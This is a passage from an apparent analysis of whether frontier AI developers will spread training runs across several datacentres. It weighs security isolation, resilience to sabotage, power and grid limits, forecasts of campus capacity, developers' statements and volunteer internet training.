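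Several methods that make distributed training cheap would have to change. Cursor and Covenant-72B used cloud storage, but a developer following OpenAI's rule would need its own storage inside the boundary. It couldn't borrow chips from another cluster for a few hours unless that cluster was isolated in the same way. New data and software would also need a controlled way in. Thiergart and colleagues, who want SL5 networks to have no outside connections, require the developer to screen everything in a separate staging area before it enters.

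Isolation also has to work when links break. OpenAI has a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and the output also stops if the control system becomes unavailable. A similar rule in a multi-site run would make a disconnected site stop training, whereas in Decoupled DiLoCo it continues. However, OpenAI's system acts on the software that runs models, so a developer would need a similar mechanism for the weight updates. A backup control link on a separate route would prevent a single cut cable from idling a working site, but it would also be one more connection to protect.

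### When more sites make a run safer

The case for distribution is stronger if the developer fears destruction as well as theft. Thiergart and colleagues point out that rival states have reason both to steal powerful models and to prevent others from building them. A fire, a bomb or a sabotaged power supply could end a run at a single site and leave the developer without a datacentre for months. With ten equal sites, the same event would remove a tenth of the computing power, and the other nine would still have the model.

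Spreading the chips across sites doesn't reduce the average amount of computing lost. If each site has a 2% yearly chance of destruction, the expected yearly loss is 2% of the total, whether the chips are at one site or ten. Using more sites makes losing a small share of the chips more likely and losing all of them less likely, which is usually preferable when a company or government depends on the run.

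An encrypted backup at another location provides much of the resilience of distributed training. It protects the model against the loss of its only site, and needs neither thousands of chips nor a fast link. But it doesn't keep the run going. A developer with a deadline would need working chips elsewhere, with enough spare capacity or time to make up for the lost site.

Additional sites offer less protection against sabotage that corrupts the model without destroying equipment. The sites merge their work, so harmful updates from one spread to the others. The developer could occasionally have two sites process the same batch and compare the results, much as Meta does to find faulty machines. Checking one batch in a hundred would add about 1% to the computing and could expose a site that consistently returned wrong gradients. But the comparison would miss sabotage of the software that all the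 sites share, because they would all produce the same wrong results.

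## Whether developers will spread their largest runs

Large developers can already link distant sites, and the network is a small part of the total cost. Whether they spread their largest runs across sites depends mainly on how much electricity they can get in one place, and how soon.

### The case for one campus

A single campus is simpler to run. Epoch AI points out that links between sites are extra points of failure, and that using several sites makes it harder to save checkpoints, schedule work and keep the copies of the model in step. The developer also faces different permitting rules, labour markets and suppliers at each site, and needs permission to lay fibre across state lines.

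A single campus also lets the developer use any training method, including those, such as tensor parallelism, that are far too slow over long distances. This flexibility matters because the investment is so large. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the typical cost at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware. If next year's best method needs constant communication, a developer with linked sites may be unable to use it. Recent changes have mostly made training easier to distribute, though, because reinforcement learning and the production of training data can easily be spread across sites.

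One campus has only one perimeter to guard, whereas each added site needs its own guards, cleared staff and hardware inspectors.

Crusoe, a datacentre company, said its planned 1.8-gigawatt (GW) campus in Wyoming could expand to 10 GW, as much power as all 23 sites in Epoch AI's design combined. Nobody has yet built a campus close to that size.

### The case for several sites

Spare electricity tends to come in blocks of hundreds of megawatts (MW). The 23 gas plants in Epoch AI's design have just over 10 GW to spare between them, or about 436 MW each on average. They have this much because grids need enough plants to meet rare peaks in demand. The plant with the most spare capacity, Rock Springs in Maryland, produces only 2% of what it could in a year. A developer might need slightly fewer than 23 campuses, because some of the plants are close together. Two in New Jersey are about a kilometre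 apart and have 895 MW between them.

A larger source is the grid itself. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Norris and colleagues (2025) that the American grid could supply another 76 GW to datacentres that agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. That is only 0.25% of the year, but a synchronous run could lose more. If all 23 sites had to pause at different times, and every pause stopped the whole run, it would lose

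23 × 22 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 5.8%

of the year. The loss would stay close to 0.25% if the other sites carried on without the paused one.

According to Epoch AI, requests for grid connections of 200 MW or more also take over 55 months (about 4.6 years) to process. Construction is often faster. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) gives construction times of just over a year to about 3.6 years for the large campuses that Epoch AI tracks.

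However, splitting a run doesn't necessarily shorten the wait. Every site in Epoch AI's design has more than 300 MW, so each would still fall into the slow category. Splitting saves time only if the developer can use existing connections, or if utilities approve flexible customers sooner. A developer can also avoid the queue by generating electricity on the campus, as xAI did for its first Colossus datacentre in Memphis, but in 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI datacentre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power.

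Utilities have reasons to prefer smaller customers. If a utility builds power lines for a 10 GW campus and the developer goes bankrupt, the utility may never find another customer of that size. Replacing a customer that uses a few hundred megawatts is much easier. A 10 GW campus would also use more electricity than some US states, and even the country's highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances.

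Training puts a further strain on the grid because thousands of chips start and stop work together, which can change a large cluster's power use by hundreds of megawatts. Microsoft smooths these swings by running extra work when power use drops, limiting the power each GPU can draw and storing energy on site. Splitting the chips among several grids reduces the swing on each.

Finally, a developer with linked sites can expand beyond its original plan by adding another site wherever electricity becomes available, whereas a single campus eventually runs out of land or power.

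### What forecasters expected

In 2024, Epoch AI forecast that single campuses could reach 1 to 5 GW by 2030. At the time, Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant beside its Pennsylvania campus, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a 5 GW campus.

For a single run spread over American sites, the forecast was 2 to 45 GW, with a central estimate of

(90 GW − 60 GW) × 33% × 80% ≈ 8 GW

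The total capacity of American datacentres would reach 90 GW in 2030 if it grew by 15% a year, and uses other than AI would need 60 GW of that. Epoch AI assumed that the largest AI company would have a third of the remainder and use 80% of its share for one training run.

The range is wide because AI gets only the capacity that other uses leave over. The same formula would give about 3 GW if total capacity grew by 10% a year instead of 15%, and almost 16 GW if it grew by 20%.

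Epoch AI also projected that a run on the existing growth trend would need about 6 GW in 2030, slightly more power than it expected the largest campus to have. But it calculated that a 5 GW campus could do the same computing if the run lasted more than 300 days. A developer that is short of power can therefore train for longer instead of linking sites, although a competitor might finish first.

By 2025, Epoch AI expected developers to choose single campuses as long as they could find enough power. It thought they would link sites for clusters above 10 GW, with each site providing a few hundred megawatts to a few gigawatts.

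Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors assumed that linking would come much sooner. In their 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, a fictional leading company has a network of campuses across the United States by late 2025. The network draws 2 GW and has the computing power of 2.5 million NVIDIA H100 chips. The company has spent billions of dollars on fibre, so bandwidth is not a bottleneck, though eavesdroppers might be able to tap the cables and their junctions.

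The scenario's power estimate was good. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's datacentre capacity in 2025 at 1.9 GW. But there is no public evidence that OpenAI joined all of it into one cluster. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) judged that OpenAI's chips were probably too poorly linked in 2024 to use more than about 100,000 in one run.

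Dean expected the leading company to use about 10 GW by December 2027. OpenAI's internal forecast is similar, at "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. A developer also uses its chips for experiments, generating data and serving customers, so one training run will not necessarily need that much.

Whether a developer needs to spread its largest run depends heavily on the share of its computing that the run takes. If a developer with 12 GW put 80% into one run, as in Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, the run would need 9.6 GW and several linked campuses. Dean expected all training runs together to take up only 20% of the leading company's computing by late 2027. That would be 2.4 GW, about what one of the largest planned campuses will draw. Most of that training would be reinforcement learning and other work after pre-training, some of which the developer could do elsewhere.

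### The largest campuses in late 2026

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, as the largest in operation. Its computing hardware can draw about 1,037 MW. The next two are xAI's Colossus 2, at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, at 824 MW. The largest planned campuses are about twice that size.

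| Campus | Planned power for computing hardware | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | 2028 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| OpenAI Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

Cooling and other equipment typically add 20% to 40%. New Carlisle therefore needs about 1.2 GW in total today, and Fairwater Wisconsin will need about 2.7 GW. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Even with that uncertainty, the 2024 forecast of 1 to 5 GW by 2030 looks sound. A 10 GW run would still need about four campuses the size of Fairwater Wisconsin.

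Computing capacity is a better guide than power to how large a run a campus can handle, because newer chips do more work per watt. Epoch AI measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. The capacity of the largest campus has doubled about every seven months since August 2024. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100 equivalents that July and no other campus to be much larger until the second half of 2027. It expected Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

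These figures give a rough idea of when runs might outgrow a single campus. Leading runs used around 6 × 10²⁶ operations at the end of 2025. If they have grown fivefold since then, in line with the recent trend, they now use about 3 × 10²⁷. At 30% utilisation and 8-bit precision, Colossus 2 could complete such a run in

3 × 10²⁷ ÷ (1.1 × 10⁶ × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3) ≈ 4.6 million seconds

or 53 days. The table extends the calculation to the end of 2028.

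| End of year | Operations in a leading run | Largest campus, in H100 equivalents | Time on that campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 million | 53 days |
| 2027 | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 million | 79 days |
| 2027, if new campuses are late | 1.5 × 10²⁸ | 1.1 million | 266 days |
| 2028 | 7.5 × 10²⁸ | 3.7 million | 395 days |

One campus would therefore be enough until some time in 2028, provided the new campuses open on schedule. Delays could make linked sites attractive a year earlier. Competing demands on a campus could do the same, because a run that used only half of the campus's chips would take twice as long. One campus could be enough for longer if developers open larger campuses in 2028 than Epoch AI had identified, or if training compute grows less than fivefold a year.

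### Which developers say they join sites

Microsoft is the most explicit about spreading a run across sites. Alistair Speirs, a general manager for its cloud infrastructure, told Microsoft's news site that "it's a network of sites supporting that one job". According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis has said that Microsoft signed deals worth more than $10 billion with fibre companies. That is about four times the $2.4 billion estimated earlier for the network in Epoch AI's 10 GW design, though Microsoft may also use the fibre for its ordinary cloud business.

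The two Fairwater sites don't yet form an unusually large cluster. Epoch AI estimates that Atlanta has 769,000 H100 equivalents and 636 MW of power for computing hardware. Wisconsin had about 450,000 H100 equivalents in May 2026, so together they have roughly as much computing capacity as Colossus 2. If Wisconsin reaches its planned size and Atlanta stays as it is, Atlanta will add only 28% to Wisconsin's power. Microsoft would need to link several more large sites before the network could do much more than a single campus.

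Microsoft may also use the network for less demanding work. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* interprets the design as keeping the backward pass and other urgent exchanges within a site and sending less urgent traffic between sites. Microsoft describes the sites as cooperating on training in nearly real time. Without a published run, it is hard to tell which description is closer to actual use.

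Google has more to gain from linking because it owns many medium-sized campuses. In mid-2026, Epoch AI estimated that Google had the equivalent of 160,000 H100s at Council Bluffs, 140,000 at Omaha, 130,000 at Lincoln and 80,000 at Papillion. These neighbouring sites, which Patel and colleagues described in 2024, have 510,000 in total, more than three times as many as the largest has alone. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* counts Google's campuses around Omaha as one cluster and those around Columbus, Ohio, as another, which makes them the two largest sites in its ranking.

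Google has also said it trained Gemini models in several datacentres, and Shilov lists it with Cisco and Marvell among the companies pursuing networks across regions. OpenAI has said less, but it used more than one cluster for GPT-4.5, and Converge Digest's *Optica Executive Forum* reports that an OpenAI keynote described AI infrastructure as becoming one distributed computer spanning racks, halls and campuses. Meta has so far put its main effort into a single location. Lee and colleagues say the Prometheus buildings there work as one machine.

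Epoch AI wrote in mid-2026 that training clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that developers had demonstrated them, but not at the largest scale. This fits Epoch's 2025 forecast better than it fits the linked network in *AI 2027*.

Developers will probably link neighbouring campuses before they split their largest pre-training runs across a continent, because the network delay between neighbouring campuses is tiny and the fibre crosses few jurisdictions. But neighbouring campuses often depend on the same regional grid, so linking them does less to overcome limited power supply. Distant sites can still generate the attempts at tasks used in reinforcement learning.

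### Training over the public internet

Volunteer projects avoid the search for a large site by pooling chips that people already own. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the computing used in the largest such runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. The volunteer runs still used only about a thousandth as much computing as leading models. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink fourfold each year and close in about five years.

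Epoch AI doubts that the projects can find enough chips to keep growing at that rate. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project, peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations per second while simulating proteins. At that speed, a 100-day run would perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, similar to the training of models such as GPT-4. A network with as much money behind it as Bitcoin's, which Epoch AI values at about $30 billion, could perform 3 × 10²⁷ operations. That would match a leading run now, but not one in 2030. Epoch AI concludes that internet training is unlikely to catch up this decade, and expects large companies to keep building datacentres because datacentres are more efficient.

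Progress in 2026 seems to have been slower than the trend. Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, within the range Epoch AI had already given for the largest runs of 2025. Unless someone has completed a much larger run since, the gap has widened to several thousandfold.

Rules that rely on training taking place in large, visible facilities would weaken if small sites were enough, but linked sites of hundreds of megawatts are still visible. Epoch AI follows the Atlanta site partly through satellite images, and at the typical cost Epoch gives, a site with 300 MW of server power would take about $13 billion to build. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, told Transformer that only around a dozen companies own datacentres capable of training on this scale, even when they spread it over several locations. Laying the fibre would also be easy to spot.

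Sites below about 100 MW are harder to detect, but a 10 GW run would need more than a hundred of them. Reinforcement learning could make spread-out training less conspicuous, because sites that only generate the model's attempts at tasks don't need large new fibre routes.
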